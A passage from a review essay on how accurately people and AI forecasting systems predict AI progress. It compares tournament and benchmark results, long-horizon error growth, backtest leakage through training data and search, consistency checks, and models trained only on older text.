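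The survey's benchmark forecasts were also less balanced than "about right" suggests, since four of the five medians were too low and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The survey looked only one year ahead, which limits the error a wrong growth rate can cause. If a quantity grows tenfold a year and a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven months, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two and 28 after three. Such errors are fully visible in forecasts of revenue and time horizons, but not in percentages near their ceiling.

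Todd's list is not a random sample of forecasts, and many of the misses share one cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

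The largest errors concerned events with no past data to extrapolate. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar award. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. Survey forecasts sometimes catch up only through large revisions. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047.

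## How general-purpose AI forecasters do on questions about AI progress

Most of the human forecasters in the previous section underestimated how fast AI would progress. Several companies now build AI systems that forecast almost anything, from elections to interest rates, and these systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions. It is much less clear whether they do as well on questions about AI, because the main tests contain few such questions and do not score them separately.

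### How a leading system works

Most leading systems are language models run by a program that takes them through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, is typical, going by the description in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current pages, and drops anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then forecast from what remains, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

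Suppose the question is whether any AI system will pass 80% on some benchmark by March. The sub-questions might include what the current record is, how fast it has risen and which companies plan to release a model before then. If five models give probabilities of 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 80%, the median is 45% and the mean is 50%. Unlike either average, a model that reads the reasoning behind the forecasts can ignore the 80% forecast if, for example, it relies on a release that the company has since postponed.

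Combining forecasts helps only up to a point. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which bots compete with a team of professionals. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, where 0 is a tie, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Leaning towards the persistence forecast in this way is good advice for most questions about the news, but it could make forecasts of AI benchmarks too low, because records have risen quickly. Running the same bot with and without the reminder would test this.

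These systems are cheap compared with human experts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and produced an answer of 7% with 212 sources. A system from another company, Preseen, answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two systems that use similar models and read the same web pages are likely to share mistakes.

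### The record on general questions

Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters (Pros) since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. The ten best bots form one team and ten Pros form the other, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. On a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots score about −9.5.

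| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring score comes from 99 questions and has a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be the better forecaster. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The Pros' summer lead was also far from significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

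The Metaculus Cup is open to people and AI systems and has about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. Partway through the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. With only about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings, so the Cup is better evidence that bots are close to the best human forecasters than that they have overtaken them.

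Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%. These results do not prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

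Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. The institute considers the market questions closer to a test of human-like judgment, because looking up figures and calculating base rates, which machines are good at, help on the database questions.

### The 2024 human baseline

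The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems with two-year-old human results. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although a randomised trial had found that teams consistently beat individuals.

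The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged part of this in its announcement. It compares the two groups by statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable as the human data get older. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that round to have the same flaw if people again work alone and forecast only once.

FutureEval does not depend on old data, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. It also found no significant difference between the two groups in 2026. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing that the Pros always won by a large margin, but that was in July, before Metaculus published the spring results. The dated baseline is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it does not explain the similar result in FutureEval.

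### Do the systems only copy the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. A system could look skilful by copying the price it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would score by copying the shown price. This is a persistence forecast, since it assumes that the crowd's view will not change. The table gives Brier Index scores as of August 2026, and the last two columns are calculated from the index.

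| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Implied Brier score | Skill against the shown price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 | −1.96 |
| ForecastBench's own models, no price shown | 51.5 | 0.235 | −1.78 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 | −0.20 |
| Copy of the shown price | 70.9 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
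| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 | 0.35 |

ForecastBench's own models were much more accurate when they saw the market price, but they would have been more accurate still if they had just repeated it. Without the price, they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. These models had no search tools, so the best current systems would probably do better than they did if neither saw the price.

Copying market prices cannot by itself explain Cassi's score. A forecaster that only copied them would score about 71, or about 72 if it looked up the live prices on the due date. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some cited them in their written reasons.

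It is harder to say whether Cassi's lead over the market is real. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once he corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because an entry that is really no better or worse than the market still has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. Before any correction, 437 entries were clearly worse. Among the other 90, chance alone would make about two appear significantly better, and two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

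Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was already leading on many of the same questions. The system's results on questions asked after July would be a cleaner test.

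Dominus writes that no entry reliably beat the price it was shown, but his tests use the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the shown price. Against the shown price, Cassi's margin would be about 0.030 instead of 0.022, and the superforecasters' about 0.025 instead of 0.017, so some entries may have reliably beaten the price they saw. The institute defends using the newer price on the grounds that systems with search tools can look it up.

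Evidence from outside ForecastBench is mixed. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. The Federal Reserve makes eight such decisions a year, so the sample is very small. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. An AI system could make money without beating the market on average, because a trader can choose which prices to bet against, whereas ForecastBench scores every question. The founder's story may also be unrepresentative, since founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

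AI forecasters' dependence on market prices matters for AI research, even if the best systems can improve on those prices. Few people trade on whether a new training method will work or which paper will be important, so a forecaster usually has no price to start from.

### Few scores for AI as a subject

None of these results is specific to questions about AI. Metaculus lists AI as one of 17 subjects in the spring tournament but breaks the scores down only by type of question. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple choice and 3.47 on numerical questions. The numerical score is the most relevant to predicting benchmark scores, but it comes from only 21 questions across all subjects.

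A breakdown by subject would mean little with so few questions. If the 99 questions that both teams answered were spread evenly across subjects, about six would concern AI. The interval around the overall score is about 3.6 points either way, and for six questions with similar variation it would be at least 15 points, too wide to tell whether the bot team was much worse than the Pros or much better.

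Some questions about AI are not about its progress. One of Metaculus's examples is whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. A system could answer this well by reading business news without being able to predict how quickly the company's models will improve.

CUSP reports results by field, but only for plain language models, not for the specialised systems that lead these tournaments. The language models predict the dates of AI advances more accurately than the dates of advances in other fields, but they show no such advantage on CUSP's other questions.

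### The claim that machines underestimate AI

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), an essay written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, presents AI progress as an exception to forecasters' success. According to the essay, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year how fast AI would advance. Its example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine reported OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

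In Todd's review of forecasts by people, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If general forecasting skill helped as much with AI as with geopolitics, we would expect superforecasters to have done better. AI forecasters share many of their habits, including starting from the status quo, so they could easily underestimate AI progress too.

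#### Where the 5% comes from

Alexander does not say who gave the 5% or link to the forecast, so it is unclear whether it came from people, machines or both, and what exactly would have counted as AI solving a problem. Two published forecasts are similar, but neither matches it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a question in which the institute asked a panel for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Substantial help is a much easier condition to meet than solving the problem, and none of the dates is the end of 2026.

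The other candidate is a question that Metaculus (2024) opened to human forecasters. In June 2026 they gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. If the chance were the same every month, the 26.5% would imply about 4% for the second half of 2026. That is close to Alexander's figure, but only 17 people had answered. The question also requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof, so OpenAI's September announcement alone would not have settled it.

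#### What one surprise can show

Someone who makes 20 independent forecasts of 5%, all correctly calibrated, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. If a critic picks out that event, the forecaster will look badly wrong. A fair test would count how many events happened out of all those the same forecaster put at about 5%.

The surprise is still some evidence that 5% was too low. The solution was four times as likely if the right forecast was 20%, so anyone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now put 80% on the higher one. But this assumes that the solution wasn't chosen as an example because it happened, and Alexander presents it as one of many failures.

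The 5% forecast was also slightly better than a statistical baseline, though both were poor. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, which gives about a 4% chance a year, or 2% for half a year. Given the actual outcome, the 2% baseline has a Brier score of 0.96 and the 5% forecast has a score of 0.90, so the skill score is about 0.06.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that the measurable quantities in the scenario advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. People wrote the scenario, so it is little evidence about how AI forecasters perform.

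### Scoring CUSP's Time Capsule

A few forecasts by machines can be scored directly. The Time Capsule, which Wu and colleagues added to CUSP, is a set of questions whose answers nobody knew when the models replied. It covers AI benchmarks as well as topics such as carbon emissions and the next superconductivity record. For several benchmarks, Wu and colleagues gave the six CUSP models the record as of April 2026 and had them predict it for October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027. The six are plain language models, which Alexander puts about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and some of them are much more than six months old.

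The most informative benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. In April, the record for systems that could use tools such as web search was 64.7%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table uses that score as the outcome for October, although the October record may have been somewhat lower, or another company's system may have scored higher.

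| Forecaster | Forecast for October 2026 | Error, in points | Skill against persistence | Forecast for April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | −0.2 | 0.98 | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | +0.8 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | −3.2 | 0.66 | 72% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71% | −3.2 | 0.66 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | −4.7 | 0.51 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | −6.2 | 0.35 | 72% |
| Persistence | 64.7% | −9.5 | 0 | 64.7% |
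| Rough trend | 82% | +8 | 0.14 | 92% |

All six models beat persistence. Five of them predicted too low a score, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B were within a point of the outcome.

The trend line comes from the same benchmark without tools, where the record rose from 21.6% in June 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026. On the log-odds scale, that is a rise of about 0.156 a month. Adding six months at this rate to the April record with tools gives:

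$$\ln\frac{0.647}{0.353}+6\times0.156\approx1.54,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.54}}\approx 82\%$$

A straight line on the ordinary scale would have given 86%. Both figures are too high, so the models also beat the trend on this question. The comparison is rough because the line passes through only two points and assumes that scores rise equally fast with and without tools. The models' median forecast of 71% would still be closer than the trend if the true October record was below about 77%.

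The models did less well on later dates. Their median forecast rises by 6.3 points in the first six months but by only 7 in the following twelve. Some slowing is reasonable as scores near their ceiling, but five months before April 2027, the record has already passed four of the six forecasts for that date. It has also passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast of 73% for October 2027. Because a record cannot fall, all five forecasts are too low.

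Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, since a record can't fall over time. GPT-OSS-20B predicts a record of 75% in October 2026 and 73% six months later. Without tools, DeepSeek R1 predicts 64% in April 2027 and 62% that October. A trend line would not have this problem, and a program could correct it by not letting any forecast fall below one for an earlier date.

Two other benchmarks in the Time Capsule leave too little room for a useful test. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the record was already 94.6%. The six forecasts for October ranged from 95.2% to 96.5%, or one to four questions above persistence. On MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, the record was 92.6%, and no model predicted a rise of more than 1.6 points.

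The Time Capsule also asked when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May 2026, a month after the 79.6% record, and all six models had predicted a later month. Persistence would have done worse, since it predicts that the record never rises.

Extending the trend in scores would probably have worked at least as well as asking the models. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the best OSWorld score rose by about 4 points a month during 2025. At that pace, gaining the remaining 3.4 points would have taken less than a month. From the end of 2025 to April 2026, the pace was closer to 2 points a month, which would have put the date in June. These dates are approximate because the survey may have used a different version of the test, but both are at least as early as any date the models could have named.

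This is the clearest case in the Time Capsule of machines underestimating AI progress. But Wu and colleagues reported the result in July 2026, when the question could have an answer only if the record had fallen quickly. An early closing date like this makes underestimates more likely to appear among the results, as it does in CUSP's other date questions.

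## Accuracy over longer horizons

Forecasts usually become less accurate and harder to test as the horizon grows. These are separate problems, because a five-year forecast may be accurate even if nobody can yet show that it is.

### How fast a trend's error grows

Suppose an analyst has twelve monthly measurements that follow a straight line, apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. She fits a line and extends it to a later month *t*. Her forecast can miss for three reasons. The new measurement will contain noise of its own, and the fitted line may be slightly too high or too low overall. Its slope may also be slightly wrong, which matters more the further *t* is from the middle of the data. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the standard error of prediction is:

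$$\text{SE}(t)=\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of measurements, *tᵢ* are their times and *t̄* is the average time. For months 1 to 12, the average is 6.5 and the sum in the denominator is 143. The standard error one month ahead is σ√(1 + 0.083 + 0.295), or about 1.2σ. It rises to 1.8σ at twelve months and 2.7σ at twenty-four.

This formula assumes that the series keeps returning to one fixed line. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a constant step and a random shock, and the shocks never fade. AI records may behave more like this, because a method that raises the record remains available to later models. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *s*, then *h* of them accumulate over *h* months. The analyst also has to estimate the constant step from only eleven monthly changes, and any error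 in it counts *h* times:

$$\text{SE}(h)=s\sqrt{h+\frac{h^2}{n-1}}$$

| Months ahead | Fitted line, in units of σ | Random walk with drift, in units of *s* | Extra error if the slope changes by 0.2σ a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2σ |
| 12 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.4σ |
| 24 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 4.8σ |
| 60 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 12σ |

Twelve measurements are often too few to show which process produced them, yet the two formulas give very different margins of error for a five-year forecast. Neither formula accounts for a change in the underlying slope, such as the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. If the slope changes by δ just after the last measurement, the forecast is off by a further δ*h*, and better fitting cannot reduce that error. In the last row, a modest change in slope adds an error about twice the fitted line's standard error.

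A forecast's skill can rise with the horizon even as its errors grow, because the baseline's errors can grow faster. For a random walk whose constant step is as large as its typical shock, the analyst's forecast has a skill of 0.45 against persistence one month ahead and 0.87 two years ahead, measured by squared error, even though its error grows eightfold. If the true step is zero, the skill at two years is −2.2, because she is extending a trend that does not exist.

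### Horizon effects in language models' forecasts

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting for outcomes by asking 24 language models about simulated worlds. They run a computer game or a disease model up to some point, describe its state to the language models and ask what happens next. They then replay the simulation 1,000 times with different random events to get a close estimate of the true probabilities. They score each language model only on its error beyond that of a forecaster who knew those probabilities, so unavoidable uncertainty does not count against it.

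In a city-building game, this excess error on numerical questions rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In a strategy game, it more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The models also set their high estimates too low. At 150 turns, outcomes exceeded their 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, when this should happen at most 25% of the time. Most quantities in that game grow strongly, so this failure resembles people's underestimates of AI companies' revenue. Lee and colleagues also found this failure in forecasts of historical US measles cases.

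In the strategy game, a simple rule did much better than the best language model. The rule adds the changes seen in other games to the current value. Its excess error was 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the model. In the city game, 11 of the 24 models beat the same kind of rule.

Yes/no questions show a less regular pattern. In the city game, the error did not rise steadily with the horizon, partly because the mix of questions changed. A June version of the benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), reports an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210, with a peak of 0.287 in between. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average at 210 turns.

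*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that language models forecast real prediction-market questions more accurately as the outcome approaches. Some beat the market price at longer lead times, but the market price adjusts faster to late news and is more accurate near the end. Here too, accuracy can rise while skill relative to the market falls. These horizons are far shorter than five years, however.

### The Metaculus AI tournament

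The best-known test of whether forecasts about AI become less accurate over longer horizons used human forecasters. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. The questions covered benchmark records, computing hardware, numbers of papers and economic indicators. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead.

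The analysis used a log score, on which a forecast that treats every value in a question's range as equally likely scores 0. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored 0 or below. A line fitted to the scores against horizon had a slope with a 95% confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.002. This is almost certainly the change per day, because the scores varied too much for 69 questions to give such a narrow interval per month or per year. A slope of −0.002 a day would lower the score by 0.73 points over a year, which is more than the average score. The data are therefore compatible with forecasts losing all their value if the horizon were a year longer, and also with a large improvement.

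The sample contains no five-year forecasts, since none could have resolved by June 2023. Many answers depended on the same few years of research, so the 69 questions provide less information than 69 independent ones would. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and numbers of papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out when the results were pooled. A longer horizon might make both errors worse without changing the overall bias.

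Evidence from longer horizons comes mostly from politics. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance at five years. A 2023 study of slowly changing political variables reported an apparently strong Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years, but a constant forecast of 8% would score about the same if about 8% of the events in such a study happened.

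### Why outcomes are few, late and correlated

A five-year forecast made in December 2026 cannot be scored until December 2031, when the model that made it will be long out of date. Fifteen years would give only three non-overlapping five-year periods.

Each period also needs many questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecast is a probability, but each question reveals only one outcome. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 660 independent questions.

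Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one new training method can raise record scores on many benchmarks at once. If forecasters' errors on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average error is only as informative as an average over about nine independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation would never raise the equivalent number of independent questions above ten.

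Correlation between outcomes also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasters in September 2024 answering political and economic questions about 2025. A careful forecaster would average over the two possible winners of the US presidential election. One who treated a single winner as certain would have about an even chance of doing extremely well. When researchers compare many forecasters, the top one may therefore have made a lucky bet.

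Rare events also make track records misleading. Sempere considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. After twenty years, the worse forecaster still has a 67% chance of being ahead.

### How backtests leak

Backtests provide many outcomes immediately, but the model's training data, the documents it searches and the questions themselves can all reveal information about those outcomes.

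#### Training data

A model may have information from after its stated knowledge cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They cannot rule out a good guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

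Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date only partly prevents leakage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between questions whose answers the models could have seen and questions whose answers they could not. Models trained to reason at length left larger gaps, even though their written reasoning showed fewer signs of later knowledge, so checking the reasoning for forbidden facts is a poor test for leakage.

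Part of such a gap may be legitimate, however, because a model has more recent information to draw on when it forecasts events soon after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. Comparing results before and after a cutoff therefore cannot separate the effect of leakage from that of more recent information.

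Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, its squared error falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)². For example, suppose that without the leak a model would give 40% to an event that happens, which has a squared error of 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

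To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Among current models, they found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. They found nothing significant in their other tests, which could have missed smaller leaks.

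#### Search results

Researchers often restrict a search engine to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this method on about 390 past questions. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated old pages without changing their dates. Others showed new headlines beside old articles, so the page for a 2016 article on North Korea's missiles revealed a launch in December 2023.

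On 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, a language model scored 0.24 with clean documents and 0.11 with documents that strongly leaked the answer (lower is better). The score with clean documents is barely better than that of always forecasting 50%, so almost all of the model's apparent skill came from leaks.

Longer backtests are more exposed to leaked information. About 46% of Google's pages contained information from after the forecast date when that date was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A five-year backtest could therefore look as accurate as a one-year backtest simply because more later information leaks into it.

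Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. A search today for AI papers from 2016 might favour those that later became famous.

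*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to block pages that reveal the outcome before the forecaster sees them. This should reduce direct leaks, but it cannot easily undo search rankings based on later knowledge. A fixed archive collected before the outcome is safer. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) also check their backtests against forecasts for markets that are still open.

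#### Chosen questions

A question's presence in a backtest can also reveal its answer, because a backtest includes only questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if a backtest run today asks whether AI will reach some milestone before 2035, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

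Writing questions from later news creates a similar problem. One data set includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that data set is similarly specific. CUSP's date questions have a related flaw because they cover only advances that happened. The only complete remedy is to write the questions before anyone knows the outcomes and to leave every possible answer open.

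### Consistency between forecasts

Some errors are visible immediately because forecasts must obey the rules of probability. The chance of an event and the chance of its opposite must add up to 100%, and the chance of a milestone by 2031 cannot be lower than the chance by 2029. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test ten such rules. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the violation is:

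$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failure. Across the forecasters they tested, some kinds of violation had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score, while others were not very informative. But the questions resolved within a few months, and the correlation may exist simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions improved neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks.

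They also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which anyone can use before then. If a five-year forecast fails a check, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster who gives a milestone a constant 10% chance each year is consistent about its date whether the true annual chance is 1% or 50%.

### Models trained only on older text

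A model trained only on text from before a given date can forecast many years past it without drawing on memorised outcomes. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained this way, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a related family with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. The 2015 version could forecast AI in 2020, and the 2019 version could forecast AI in 2024. Repeating this for each year would give far more five-year results than waiting for new forecasts to resolve, although neighbouring periods would overlap.

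Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie, a model Nick Levine and colleagues trained with a 1930 cutoff, can name the US president in 1936. Later text can get in because libraries add modern notes to old books, and because teaching a model to answer questions usually requires examples written by present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore restrict answers to words from the old source text and a short list of common function words.

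These models are also weak. The 1913 model answers 43% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. He and colleagues therefore describe results from dated models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If a 2015 model predicted 2020 well, that would be good evidence that some AI progress is predictable five years ahead, but its failure would be only weak evidence about how a modern model would do. The handicap may be small for some tasks, since *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) found that dated models did almost as well as undated ones in an investment test.

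To try to measure how far talkie's knowledge reaches, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) calculate in *Introducing talkie* how improbable descriptions of historical events are under the model. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that across nearly 5,000 events, this improbability, or surprise, climbs sharply after 1930, peaks in the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off. The levelling off does not mean that forecasts stop getting worse after thirty years, because the measure also reacts to unfamiliar names and vocabulary, and it is not the model's estimate of the chance that an event will happen.

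Researchers can also use dated models as a baseline when checking for leakage. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models on past US economic growth, giving them only a date. Models that could not have seen the answers in training still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, apparently by using general associations with different periods. An AUC of 0.60 from an undated model on the same questions is therefore not evidence of memory, even though it beats the 0.50 expected from guessing.

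### Short-term indicators

Another approach is to score what a five-year forecast implies for next year. Suppose one forecaster expects METR's time horizon to double every seven months and another expects it to grow tenfold a year. The first forecast implies 3.3-fold growth after one year and 380-fold growth after five, while the second implies tenfold and 100,000-fold growth. A precise measurement after one year could therefore provide evidence for one forecast over the other four years before they come due. Some measurements are too imprecise for this, such as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which could not rule out either growth rate.

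A third forecaster might expect tenfold growth until 2028 and a plateau afterwards. No indicator before 2028 can distinguish this forecast from the second, so short-term results test the current growth rate much better than they test how long it will last.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer horizons. Sempere notes that expecting slow change helps with short-term questions but may hurt over many years. He also discusses asking forecasters what another group will predict a year from now. That question can be answered within a year, but both groups may be wrong in the same way.

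### Automatically generated questions

Language models can now write and resolve questions in large numbers. Bosse and colleagues used a chain of language-model agents to turn news articles and company forecasts into precise questions, reject unclear ones and later look up the answers. The agents produced 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025. Judging by 100 that a human expert checked, about 96% were sound, and the system resolved about 95% correctly. Checking by hand averaged 13 minutes per question.

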